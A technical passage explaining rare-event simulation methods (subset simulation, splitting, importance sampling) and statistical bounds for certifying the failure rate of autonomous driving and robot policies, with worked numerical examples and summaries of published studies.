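If the failure probability p is 0.0001, estimating it by direct simulation with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million runs. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) needed 26 hours to run a truck's planning software through 2,000 simulated highway episodes. At that speed, a million runs would take about 18 months.

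A failure-free test needs fewer runs, since about 30,000 without a failure support a 95% upper bound of 0.0001 on the failure probability. But a policy whose failure probability is exactly 0.0001 has only a 5% chance of passing, and a designer can't use a count of zero to compare two good policies. Rare-event methods are designed to get more information from each run. Subset simulation approaches failure in stages, while importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur and corrects the estimate for the excess.

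### Subset simulation

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced subset simulation in 2001. It treats a rare failure as the last of several nested events, each fairly common given the one before. If F₁ contains F₂, which contains F₃, which contains the failure event F, then

P(F) = P(F₁) P(F₂ | F₁) P(F₃ | F₂) P(F | F₃)

On the wet road, each event can be "the smallest safety margin on the trip is below a threshold", with the threshold decreasing from one event to the next until it reaches zero.

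1. Draw 1,000 roads, run the policy on each, and record the smallest margin.
2. Keep the 100 roads with the smallest margins. The largest margin among them becomes the first threshold, so P(F₁) is about 0.1.
3. Start a chain from each of the 100 roads. Alter the current road slightly at random, run the policy on it, and move to the new road if its margin is below the threshold. Otherwise count the current road again. Nine steps in each chain give 900 further roads, or 1,000 with the starting ones.
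4. Set a lower threshold in the same way and repeat until at least a tenth of the roads in a level are failures. Then multiply the level probabilities.

The random alteration must preserve the original distribution of roads. If standard normal weights ξ describe the road, as in the Karhunen–Loève expansion, one suitable choice is ξ′ = √(1 − a²) ξ + aζ, where ζ is a fresh set of standard normal values and a, between 0 and 1, sets the step size.

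Four levels with a probability of 0.1 each give a failure probability of 0.0001 and take 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 runs. The relative standard error would be about 19% if all the roads within a level were independent, but neighbouring roads in a chain resemble each other. If this quadruples the variance at each of the last three levels, the error rises to about 34%. Plain Monte Carlo would still need about 85,000 runs to reach the same error.

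The size of that increase depends on how freely the chains move, which testers cannot know in advance for a new policy, so the estimate has no automatic confidence bound. The method also needs failures to lie near roads with small margins. If a reflection makes a network accelerate suddenly, the roads close to that failure may have comfortable margins, and the first level will discard them.

#### A test on injury risk

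Repeating the whole calculation shows how much the estimate varies, but it does not reveal an error common to all the repetitions. Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues (2025) repeated theirs 36 times in *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation*. They tested an adaptive cruise control, deliberately limited to seeing 30 m ahead, against cars that cut in front of it. They drew the scenarios from a 15-variable statistical model fitted to 12,443 recorded cut-ins. The margin measured how much of its braking capacity the car needed and, in a collision, the impact speed. Published injury curves converted impact speeds into injury probabilities.

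| Per million cut-ins | Subset simulation, mean of 36 repetitions | Standard deviation between repetitions | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries or worse | 21 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Critical injuries or worse | 2.2 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Simulations used | about 96,000 per repetition | | 193 million |

Subset simulation needed about 2,000 times fewer runs than Monte Carlo, but its estimates were 3.2 and 4.2 times as high. Its estimates differed by only about 12% between repetitions, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

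Collisions missing from the Monte Carlo runs cannot explain the gap. Gyllenhammar and colleagues suggest that the injury curves may be responsible, since those runs contained none of the most violent collisions. But to add 14 serious injuries per million cut-ins, such collisions would have to happen at least 14 times per million, or some 2,800 times in 193 million runs. The first level may have contributed to the gap, because it passed on 5% of its runs while the published weights are based on 10%. Without an adjustment for this, the estimates would be twice as high as they should be. The error here was on the cautious side, but the method does not guarantee that.

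The search also exposed a flaw in the traffic model, which started some of the worst "cut-ins" with the other car already in the same lane. Rare-event methods depend heavily on the extremes of the model that supplies the driving conditions, where engineers have the least data.

#### Splitting a run partway through

Adaptive multilevel splitting uses the same product of probabilities but copies runs partway through. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, applied it to a simulated highway lane change in which random perception errors cause the failures. At each stage, they discard the safest runs and replace each one by copying a surviving run up to the moment its margin first fell below the threshold, then simulating the rest with new random errors. The estimate converges to the true probability as the number of runs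 grows. They report better estimates than Monte Carlo and importance sampling with fewer simulations.

The perception errors come from a Gaussian process trained on real sensor data, so they can depend on distance and on whether something hides the obstacle. Splitting a wet-road trip would require sampling the friction ahead from the random field, conditioned on the friction the vehicle has already crossed. Otherwise, the copied run would contain an impossible jump in friction. If the policy has a memory, the copy must also include its contents.

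### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws conditions x from a proposal distribution q instead of their true distribution f, and weights each run by

w(x) = f(x) / q(x)

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs. On average, it equals the true probability if q can produce every condition in which the policy fails.

At a single point on the wet road, friction falls below 0.25 with a probability of about 0.0009. Shifting the proposal's mean from 0.5 to 0.25 produces a failure in half of all draws. A draw of 0.25 has an importance weight of 0.0076, and lower values have smaller weights. About 350 draws from this proposal give a relative standard error of 10%, compared with about 112,000 for plain Monte Carlo.

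For a driving policy, nobody knows beforehand where to move the mean, so the cross-entropy method adjusts the proposal in rounds, each time fitting it to the runs that came closest to failure. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues used adaptive importance sampling to test a highway driving system with learned perception and control, and reported a speed-up of 2 to 20 times over Monte Carlo. In 2019, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha assessed OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system. Sinha and colleagues presented neural bridge sampling in 2020, which moves samples gradually from ordinary conditions towards failures. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), judge that the 2019 and 2020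 methods generally work only with few variables, or else may need expert knowledge or a differentiable system.

### Failures that the proposal misses

Suppose a policy fails in strong crosswinds. Gusts from the left cause failure with probability 0.00006 and gusts from the right with probability 0.00004, for a total of 0.0001. If the wind follows a normal distribution, failure begins at about 3.85 standard deviations from the mean on the left and 3.94 on the right. An engineer who has seen only failures on the left centres the proposal on the left failure region.

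After 10,000 runs, the estimate will be close to 0.00006, with a reported standard error of about 2%. The usual 95% interval, from about 0.0000575 to 0.0000625, excludes the true value. The estimator is still correct on average, because a failure on the right would have a weight of at least six billion. But each run has only about three chances in 10¹⁵ of producing a failure on the right, so in practice the engineer never sees one.

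Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that this happens generally in such two-sided problems. As failures become rarer, the true relative variance grows exponentially, while the variance calculated from the runs stays small with high probability. An earlier version, *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), contains the same warning.

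Delecki and colleagues observed the error in an experiment where a controller balances a pendulum that can fall to the left or the right, with a failure probability of about 0.00002. Over ten trials of 50,000 runs, the cross-entropy method sampled falls in only one direction, so its estimates were on average 54% too low, with a spread of only 5%. Their own method sampled falls in both directions, and its estimates were on average 4% too low. That difference is within the uncertainty of the reference value, which was based on only about 200 failures in ten million Monte Carlo runs.

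#### Deep Importance Sampling

Deep Importance Sampling maps the failure region before sampling from it, to avoid missing causes of failure. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) trains a neural network on an initial set of runs to separate dangerous conditions from safe ones. An optimiser then finds the most likely dangerous condition, a design point in the sense of FORM. It excludes the part of the region beyond that point, finds the most likely condition in what remains, and repeats until nothing is left. The proposal is an equally weighted mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each design point.

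This finds every design point on the network's map. If the initial runs contained no failures in gusts from the right, the map may show none there, which would again make the estimate too low.

A more cautious version, which Arief and colleagues analysed in 2021, enlarges the mapped region until it is certain to contain every real failure. It then estimates the probability of the enlarged region, which is an upper bound on the failure probability. This guarantee assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that making conditions more extreme never turns a failure into a success. If a policy can handle some combination of rain and darkness, it must also handle every combination that is milder in both, so the method treats only conditions milder than a tested success as safe. Li and colleagues call a similar property rationality, and most of the autopilots they tested lacked it. The bound also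 requires a known distribution of conditions.

The 2022 experiments show how much this caution inflates the estimate. In one, a car with a simple controller had another car cut in ahead of it while a third followed close behind, and it crashed with a probability of about 0.00002. The plain version's estimate was within 1% of a Monte Carlo reference, although that reference came from a million runs with only about 20 crashes. The cautious version gave 5.3 times the reference value, and a refinement that collects the initial runs in batches gave 2.5 times. By the researchers' own measure of error, Monte Carlo needed 2.4 times as many runs as the plain version.

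The other experiment estimated how often random noise in an image makes a traffic-sign classifier fail. The plain version needed 43 times fewer runs than Monte Carlo, and the cautious bound was 14 times the reference value. For still weaker noise, the plain version needed 659 times fewer runs, though the researchers calculated the number of Monte Carlo runs instead of carrying them out. The search for design points took 72 hours and stopped after finding 100, although there were far more. Even a perfect map does not protect against causes of failure that an incomplete search misses.

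### A confidence bound for weighted runs

A simpler way to limit the weights is to draw some runs from the true distribution. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) draw a fraction α of the runs from a distribution concentrated on suspected failures and the rest from the true distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), because the density of this mixture is everywhere at least 1 − α times the true density.

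Bounded weights allow a confidence bound that holds for a finite number of runs. Let Z be the weight of a run if it fails and zero otherwise, and let m and V be the mean and variance of Z over N runs. With confidence 1 − δ, the failure probability is at most

m + √(2V ln(2/δ) / N) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α))

This is an empirical Bernstein bound, adapted from a 2009 theorem by Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil. The runs must be independent and the proposal must be chosen before they begin, but it need not cover every cause of failure. In the crosswind example with α = 0.5 and 10,000 runs, half the runs use ordinary wind, and there is still an 82% chance that none of them fails in a gust from the right. If none does, the estimate is again about 0.00006, but at 95% confidence the last term alone adds 0.0017, so the bound remains well above the true value.

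The last term also means that bounding the probability of very rare failures takes many runs. At 95% confidence the bound is at least 8.6/N, even if V is zero and α is tiny, whereas a failure-free Monte Carlo test gives a bound of 3/N. With α = 0.5 and a perfect guess about where the failures lie, the weighted bound becomes tighter than the ordinary one only when N is large enough for plain Monte Carlo to produce about 90 failures, which is 900,000 runs for a failure probability of 0.0001.

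Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on more frequent failures. For a simulated drone with a failure probability of about 0.0137, a million runs gave a weighted bound of 0.0138 and an ordinary binomial bound of 0.0143, both at 99.9999% confidence. In a braking test for adaptive cruise control, with a failure probability of 0.00845, the weighted bound approached the true value faster than the binomial bound as the number of runs grew. These results do not carry over to policies that fail once in 10,000 trips, for which an unweighted test may well give a better bound.

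### Finding failures without estimating their rate

*Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The widely used academic toolboxes S-TaLiRo, Breach and VerifAI search for failures but do not estimate their probability.

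Warner and colleagues tested a commercial truck planner by adding random errors to the truck's estimate of a nearby vehicle's position while that vehicle cut in front of it. They searched for collisions in two ways. Adaptive stress testing trains a second learning system to choose the errors, rewarding it for collisions and for errors that are likely under an assumed noise model. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on sequences of errors, keeps the 30% of its outputs that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains on those, and repeats.

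| Method | Runs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | about 3% |

The percentages measure the success of the search, not how often the truck would crash. Only the Monte Carlo result can be used to bound the crash rate, and it supports a 95% bound of about 0.15% per episode under the assumed noise. Adaptive stress testing found collisions for about two cents of computing each, but they tended to follow a single pattern. Diffusion-based sampling found fewer but more varied collisions, caused by more likely errors. Of its nine collisions, four were unavoidable given the truck's brakes, and Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the planner.

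They did not measure a real sensor's noise. They treat their noise model as an upper limit and argue that a truck with a better sensor should be at least as safe. This again assumes that milder conditions are never worse. They also overlook that a small, persistent error can mislead a planner more than large errors that partly cancel.

The commercial planner's failures were much harder to find than those of the simpler driver model that earlier studies often used, which crashed in 40.1% of the same Monte Carlo tests. But the planner chooses its path by a hierarchy of rules and numerical optimisation, not by a learned policy. The cruise controls and simulated drivers in the other recent studies described here are not learned policies either, so it remains uncertain how well these methods estimate the failure rate of a neural network that drives.

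| Method | Finds examples of failure | Estimates the failure probability | Confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | Yes, often of one kind | No | No |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | Yes, more varied | No | No |
| Plain Monte Carlo | Only if failures are common | Yes | Yes |
| Subset simulation and splitting | Yes | Yes | Not automatically |
| Importance sampling | Yes | Yes, if the proposal covers every cause | Only with bounded weights or similar conditions |

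### Searching over a whole road

None of these driving studies drew its conditions from a spatial random field, which has many more variables than a cut-in. The Karhunen–Loève expansion of the 2 km wet road has about 33 variables, or about 250 if the correlation length is 5 m. A 2 km by 2 km map needs about 760, even with a correlation length of 50 m. Random sensor errors at every time step add hundreds or thousands more.

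Importance weights multiply across variables, so small mismatches accumulate. If a proposal draws each variable with a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, each variable that has no influence on failure raises the average squared weight by about 1.5%. With 33 such variables, the average rises by a factor of 1.7, with 250 by 46, and with 760 by more than 100,000. The number of runs needed rises roughly in proportion. A proposal for a random field should therefore change only the few variables that matter for failure.

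Delecki and colleagues reduce the problem by training a network to choose disturbances one step at a time, based on the current state. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios at each step. In their driving test, a rule-based car approaches a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Five disturbances at each of 100 time steps control how the pedestrian moves and where the car perceives the pedestrian to be. The network chooses five values at a time, whereas a proposal for the whole run would have to be fitted to 500 variables at once. The true failure probability was about 0.00006, so 50,000 Monte Carlo runs would produce about three collisions. With the same number of runs, the new method's estimate was on average 2% too low, with a spread of 13% between trials.

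A simulator could use the same idea to generate the road a few metres at a time as the vehicle advances, provided the state includes the friction already generated nearby.

A random field adds another difficulty because the slippery patch can be anywhere. A proposal that always puts it at 300 m misses almost all the risk. In subset simulation, a chain that starts with a patch at 300 m is unlikely to move it to 1,700 m, and after several levels most of the surviving roads may descend from a few of the original ones. If the policy has trouble at one unusual junction, the search can miss failures there altogether.

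For Gaussian fields, Robert Adler, Jose Blanchet and Jingchen Liu published an efficient solution in 2012. For a stationary road, its simplest form is to choose a place on the road at random, draw a friction below the failure threshold there, and then draw the rest of the road conditional on that value. A road with a 20 m slippery stretch can arise from any point in that stretch, so the method produces it more often than one with a 10 m stretch. The weight corrects for this:

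w = (expected slippery length on an ordinary road) / (slippery length on the sampled road)

At 11.4 m/s, about one point in 72,000 on the wet road is too slippery, so the expected slippery length over 2 km is 2.8 cm. A slippery patch averages about 28 m. Dividing the expected length by the average patch length gives a failure probability of about 0.001, consistent with the outcrossing calculation. About 60 sampled roads give a relative standard error of 10%, whereas plain Monte Carlo needs 100,000.

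With a learned policy, each sampled road also needs a rollout, because the policy may slow down in time. The policy that misses one slippery patch in ten fails on about 0.5% of trips, and estimating that rate to within 10% would take roughly 1,500 rollouts instead of 20,000. But this proposal produces only roads with a slippery patch. If glare on a dry stretch can also make the policy fail, the estimate will omit those failures, and its calculated error will still be small. Including some ordinary roads makes it possible to observe such failures, though finding rare ones will still take many rollouts.

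## Turning a finite set of tests into a certificate

Rare-event methods help a designer find failures and compare policies. The most direct evidence for a certificate is a test of the finished policy in environments it has never met. Computing the bound takes one line, but the result is valid only if the testers keep to rules they set before the test:

1. Freeze the policy, including every adjustable setting. Any later change starts a new test.
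2. Write down the failure event, the unit of exposure, the conditions and the confidence level.
3. Fix the number of runs, n.
4. Draw n new environments independently from the stated conditions. None of them may have played a part in training, tuning or choosing the policy.
5. Run the policy once in each and count the failures, k.
6. Compute the bound from n and k.

The written definition of failure should also cover runs that end early. If testers can discard a failed run as a simulator fault after looking at it, k is no longer an accurate count of the policy's failures. Counting every aborted run as a failure is the safe choice.

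### The exact binomial bound

With independent runs and a constant failure probability p, the number of failures has a binomial distribution. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the exact bound for it in 1934. The upper bound at confidence 1 − δ is the value of p that solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

This is the largest failure probability at which a test would produce k or fewer failures with probability δ. With k = 0 it becomes the clean-test formula, which requires 2,995 runs without a failure to certify a failure-rate bound of 0.001 at 95% confidence.

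If one of the 2,995 runs fails, the bound rises to 0.158% and the policy misses the target. A test that allows one failure has to be longer. The equation is then

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

and with p = 0.001 it gives n = 4,742. Longer tests can allow more failures, and they are kinder to good policies.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed to certify 0.001 at 95% | Chance that a policy failing once in 5,000 runs passes |
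|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 75% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 93% |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 99.9% |

A policy with one-fifth of the target failure rate thus fails the shortest test almost half the time. The testers have to choose a row before they start.

Tests on real robots are seldom this long. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) note that researchers commonly evaluate learned robot policies with fewer than 50 runs. Fifty runs without a failure support a bound of 5.8%. To get more from small samples, Vincent and colleagues use a slightly tighter bound from the statistics literature, which adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes to achieve exactly the stated confidence. The randomness is statistically defensible but awkward for a safety certificate, because two testers with identical data can report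 different bounds. At 95% confidence, one in twenty failure-free test series would even yield a certificate that the policy never fails.

### Bounds on cost

Some failures are worse than others, so an operator may want to limit the cost of a trip as well as the probability of failure. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, give bounds for both. For failure probability they use the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound. For expected cost they need a known ceiling, because a tiny chance of an enormous cost can raise the average without ever appearing in the test. The method sorts the n observed costs, replaces the cheapest fraction

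e = √(−ln δ / (2n))

with the ceiling, and takes the average.

This bound can be very cautious when costs are rare. Suppose that a trip on the wet road can cost at most €1 million and that all 2,995 simulated trips cost nothing. The fraction e is 2.2%, so the bound on the expected cost is about €22,400 per trip. On the same data, the clean-test bound limits the share of trips that cost anything to 0.1%, and hence the expected cost to €1,000 per trip.

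A third measure is conditional value-at-risk, the average cost of the worst trips. At 95% confidence, the method needs about 600 runs before it can give a bound below the cost ceiling for the worst 5% of trips, and about 1.5 million for the worst 0.1%. Bounding the cost that 99.9% of trips stay below takes only 2,995 runs, but that bound doesn't measure how bad the remaining trips are.

Vincent and colleagues tested the bounds on simulated walking and swimming robots, computing each one 1,000 times from fresh batches of 100 runs. Each bound held in at least the stated 80% of cases, although those on expected and tail cost were loose. The formulas don't depend on the complexity of the policy or the robot, but they require independent runs and a simulator that reproduces reality exactly. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition ever holds perfectly.

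### Choosing the best of several policies

Luck also distorts a bound when an engineer tests many policies and keeps the one that did best. Vincent and colleagues calculate how much this can reduce confidence. If an engineer tests 100 identical policies separately and computes a bound with 95% confidence for each, the lowest bound may hold with a confidence of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

To restore the overall confidence for c candidates, the engineer computes each bound with the smaller error probability

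1 − (1 − δ)^(1/c)

For 100 candidates and δ = 0.05, this is 0.000513, and certifying 0.001 then takes 7,572 runs of each policy without a failure, or about 757,000 in all. Choosing a policy first, on any available evidence, and then testing only that one takes far fewer runs, with 2,995 new environments being enough.

The formula assumes that each policy has its own independent runs. Engineers often test all the candidates on the same simulated roads, which makes comparisons fairer but makes the results dependent. In that case, dividing δ by c is the safe correction, and it raises the requirement only to 7,598 runs per policy.

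### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose a test of 2,995 runs produces one failure, and the testers extend it to 4,742 runs to try to pass under the second row of the table. Each row is valid as a separate plan, but switching between them gives a bad policy two chances to pass. A policy with a failure rate just above one in a thousand has a 5% chance of passing the first test. It also has a 2.6% chance of failing once in the first 2,995 runs and not at all in the next 1,747, so its total chance of a false certificate is 7.6%. If the testers would also extend the test after a second and a third failure, the chance rises to about 11%.

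If testers can keep testing indefinitely, the guarantee disappears. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a 95% bound recomputed after every run is certain to fall below the true failure probability eventually. Testers who stop when it does will report a false bound.

An anytime-valid bound prevents this because, with probability at least 1 − δ, it stays at or above the true value after every run simultaneously. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this condition is equivalent to the bound being valid at every stopping time that testers might choose from the data. Testers who want to be free to stop at any time therefore need a bound that meets this condition.

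One way to construct such a bound is to treat the test as a series of bets. To certify that p is below 0.001, the tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that p is 0.001 or more. The tester chooses a lower rate in advance, say 0.0002. After each success, the stake is multiplied by

(1 − 0.0002) / (1 − 0.001) ≈ 1.0008

and after each failure by 0.0002/0.001, or 0.2. If p is exactly 0.001, these bets are fair, and if p is higher, they lose money on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a player with such bets has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. The tester can therefore stop and issue a 95% certificate whenever the stake reaches 20.

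With no failures, a policy passes after 3,743 runs, about 25% more than the 2,995 the fixed test needs. Each failure adds about 2,011 runs. In return, the tester doesn't have to decide beforehand how many failures to allow. A policy with a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 will eventually pass, after about 6,300 runs on average, whereas it would pass the fixed test only 55% of the time.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) uses a betting method of this kind to decide whether a candidate policy is safe. Its proof assumes that the candidate stays fixed during each test and is not trained on the test data. Betting only solves the problem of when to stop testing, so if engineers change the policy after a failure, the stake goes back to 1. *AnyRank* (2026) extends sequential testing to ranking several robot policies, and notes that robotics researchers usually rely on approximations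 that need more runs than their hardware budgets allow.

Some anytime-valid formulas are poorly suited to rare failures. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper about experiments on the inner workings of neural networks, uses a simple one that applies Hoeffding's inequality after every run. It allots an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²) to the nth run, so the total over an endless test is δ. Certifying a failure probability of at most 0.001 this way would take about 19 million runs without a failure, because Hoeffding's bound doesn't get tighter when results vary little, as they do when failures are rare.

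### Many runs on few maps

Suppose engineers have 100 independently drawn maps of the wet road and run the policy 30 times on each, with different sensor noise and starting positions. None of the 3,000 runs fails. The clean-test formula with n = 3,000 gives a bound of 0.1%, but runs on one map share the same slippery patches, so they are not independent.

Suppose 2% of all maps contain a place where the policy always fails. The true failure probability on a new map is then 2%. There is a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 sampled maps has such a place, in which case all 3,000 runs succeed and the engineers would certify a failure rate 20 times lower than the real one.

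The engineers can get a valid bound by counting maps rather than runs. If they take one run from each map, they have 100 independent draws of a map and a run, with no failures. The clean-test formula with n = 100 gives a bound of 2.95%. Without further assumptions, the other 2,900 runs cannot lower this bound, because the policy may behave the same way every time it drives on a given map.

If some runs fail, the engineers can count a map as failed when at least one of its runs fails. Two failed maps out of 100 give a bound of 6.2% on the probability that a map fails. This bound also holds for the failure probability of a single run, because any failed run makes its map count as failed.

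The maps must be independent of one another. Maps of neighbouring streets in the same shower share their weather, so together they count as one sample. Manoharan and colleagues tested their occlusion-aware planner on only six synthetic terrains. Even if none of the 180 runs had failed, the upper bound on the failure rate for a new terrain would have been 39% at 95% confidence.

#### The design effect

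Counting maps treats the 30 runs on each as worth no more than one, which is often too harsh. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people in one household. In 1965 Leslie Kish described a correction called the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to groups of texts by the same writer. With m runs on each map it is approximately

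1 + (m − 1)r

where r, the intra-class correlation, is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between maps. With m = 30 and r = 0.2 the design effect is 6.8, so 3,000 runs are worth about 441 independent ones. Putting 441 into the clean-test formula gives a bound of 0.68%.

That is only an approximation, because the design effect describes the variance of an estimated failure rate, while the clean-test bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) makes the same distinction and warns that an effective sample size cannot exactly replace the real one in a coverage guarantee. Several patterns of failure have the same correlation of 0.2 but lead to different bounds.

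| How failures are spread over maps, with r = 0.2 | 95% bound after 3,000 clean runs |
|---|---|
| Certain failure on a few maps, the same small chance on all others | 0.12% |
| Failure probabilities that follow a beta distribution | 0.33% |
| Failure in about one run in five on a few maps, none elsewhere | 0.61% |
| Design effect, 441 effective runs | 0.68% |

The bound from the design effect is conservative for all three patterns here if r is 0.2. But a test without failures gives no information about r, since every outcome is the same, so the engineers must get its value from another source. The bound depends heavily on that value. It would be 0.24% with r = 0.05 and 1.5% with r = 0.5.

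Using the value of r from a more common event, such as hard braking, is risky. *The Exceedance Design Effect* reports an experiment on documents in which the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile. The correlation for rare failures could be lower than for hard braking, but it could be much higher if the policy fails only at particular places.

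When maps are easy to simulate, the engineers can avoid the problem by running the policy once on each of 3,000 maps. Repeated runs on the same map are more useful when each new place is expensive to survey, or when the engineers want to know how the policy performs in one place over a long time.

### When independence itself is in doubt

Testers may also suspect dependence without knowing where it comes from. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model a sequence of tests with two numbers, the failure probability x and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. The probability of n successes in a row is

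(1 − x) (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 1, every test repeats the first outcome, so the probability of n successes is 1 − x and n successes give no more evidence than one. If λ is between x and 1, failures come in streaks with an average length of 1/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.9, the 95% bound after 2,995 successes is about 1%, ten times the bound for independent tests.

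Salako and Zhao have the assessor state a prior distribution for x and the probabilities that successive results are positively or negatively correlated, but the assessor does not need to know λ. A theorem then gives the lowest posterior confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs can produce. This extends conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues describe, to dependent tests.

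A simplified calculation shows how much a small doubt about independence can matter. Suppose that, before testing, an assessor gives 90% probability to a failure rate of 0.0005 and 10% to a rate of 0.01. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, 2,995 successes all but rule out the higher rate. Now suppose the assessor assigns one of those ten percentage points to the case where the rate is 0.01 and the tests are completely dependent. After the same 2,995 successes, confidence in the lower rate is about 95%.

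After 10,000 successes, confidence drops to 38%. Even a policy with a failure rate of 0.0005 has less than a 1% chance of so long a streak, whereas the streak would be unsurprising if the test outcomes were completely dependent. In the theorem, too, worst-case confidence eventually falls towards zero as successes accumulate, unless the prior gives some probability to a policy that never fails.

Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make assessments "extremely optimistic". They designed their model for systems that act on demand, such as a nuclear plant's protection system, and it links only successive tests, so it does not exactly describe runs that share maps. Its practical lesson still applies to driving. When dependence is a serious possibility, more runs of the same kind cannot remove the doubt. Testers need evidence that the runs are independent, and the easiest way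 to get it is to draw a new environment for each run.

### Certificates with two levels

An operator who runs one bus route for years needs to know whether the policy could perform badly on that route. An average over all routes does not show this. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of question. Its certificate bounds the share of new environments, or tasks, in which a policy reaches a required average performance.

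The method first computes a lower confidence bound on the policy's success rate in each sampled environment. It then counts how many of these bounds reach the required level and works out what that count implies for an unsampled environment. Because each bound may be wrong, the calculation allows for a few wrong bounds and includes the probability that there are more.

For the 100 maps with 30 clean runs each, setting the error probability of each map's bound to 0.0001 gives every map a certified success rate of 73%. The theorem then shows, with 95% overall confidence, that the policy reaches this rate on at least 90% of new maps. With 10,000 clean runs per map, the certified success rate would rise to 99.9%, but the 90% would not change. Only more maps can improve that figure, and 1,000 maps would raise it to about 98%.

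This is poor evidence about the next single trip. Even with a million clean runs, the two-level certificate would imply only that a trip on a new map fails with probability below about 10%, while counting each of the 100 maps as one trial gives a bound of 2.95%. Schnitzer and colleagues make the same distinction and advise using one run per environment for a guarantee about the next episode, because repeated runs in one environment are independent only given that environment.

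The experiments covered a grid world, two simulated walking robots and a navigation task. The certified shares never exceeded reference values from ten million runs per environment type, and came close to those values where the policy was most reliable.

The theorem extends one in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025). The earlier method splits the sampled environments into a training set for producing the policy and a verification set for producing the certificate. For each verification environment, it uses recorded runs to build a model with a range for every transition probability, then calculates the policy's worst-case performance within those ranges.

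With 300 verification environments and an error probability of 0.0001 in each, the probability that all the models are correct is only 97%, which is too low for a certificate at 99% confidence. The theorem therefore requires only a stated number of the models to be correct. This weakens the bound only slightly, because it is very unlikely that more than a few are wrong.

In one example, a drone must reach a target without hitting obstacles in unknown wind. With 99% confidence, the chance that new wind conditions push its success probability below 0.71 is at most 2.7%. In a test of 1,000 new conditions, the success probability fell below 0.71 in 0.3% of them. The certificate is sound, but a drone could meet it while failing in 29% of flights in every kind of wind, so the required success rate matters as much as the risk of falling below it. The drone model also had just 4,096 states. A policy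 that drives from camera images has no such short list of states, so the main advantage of the 2026 method is that it needs only the outcomes of runs.

### Bounds that use the training data

All these certificates require environments that the policy has not trained on. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") use the training environments instead. David McAllester introduced them in the late 1990s, and *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) applied them to robots, training policies to minimise an upper bound on their expected loss in new environments. The simulated examples included obstacle avoidance and grasping with neural networks.

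The method works with a distribution over policies. Before seeing the data, the designer chooses a prior distribution P₀, for instance a random spread around some initial network weights. Training turns it into another distribution P, and the vehicle draws its policy from P. The bound charges for the change through the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖P₀), which is zero if training changes nothing and grows as P moves away from P₀. In a version that Andreas Maurer proved in 2004, if no policy drawn from P fails in any of N training environments, the average failure probability in new ones is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most

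1 − exp(−(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N / δ)) / N)

With N = 3,000 and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.26% if the divergence is zero, 1.2% if it is 30, and 63% if it is 3,000. A test with no failures on 3,000 new environments gives a bound of 0.1%, however the policy was trained.

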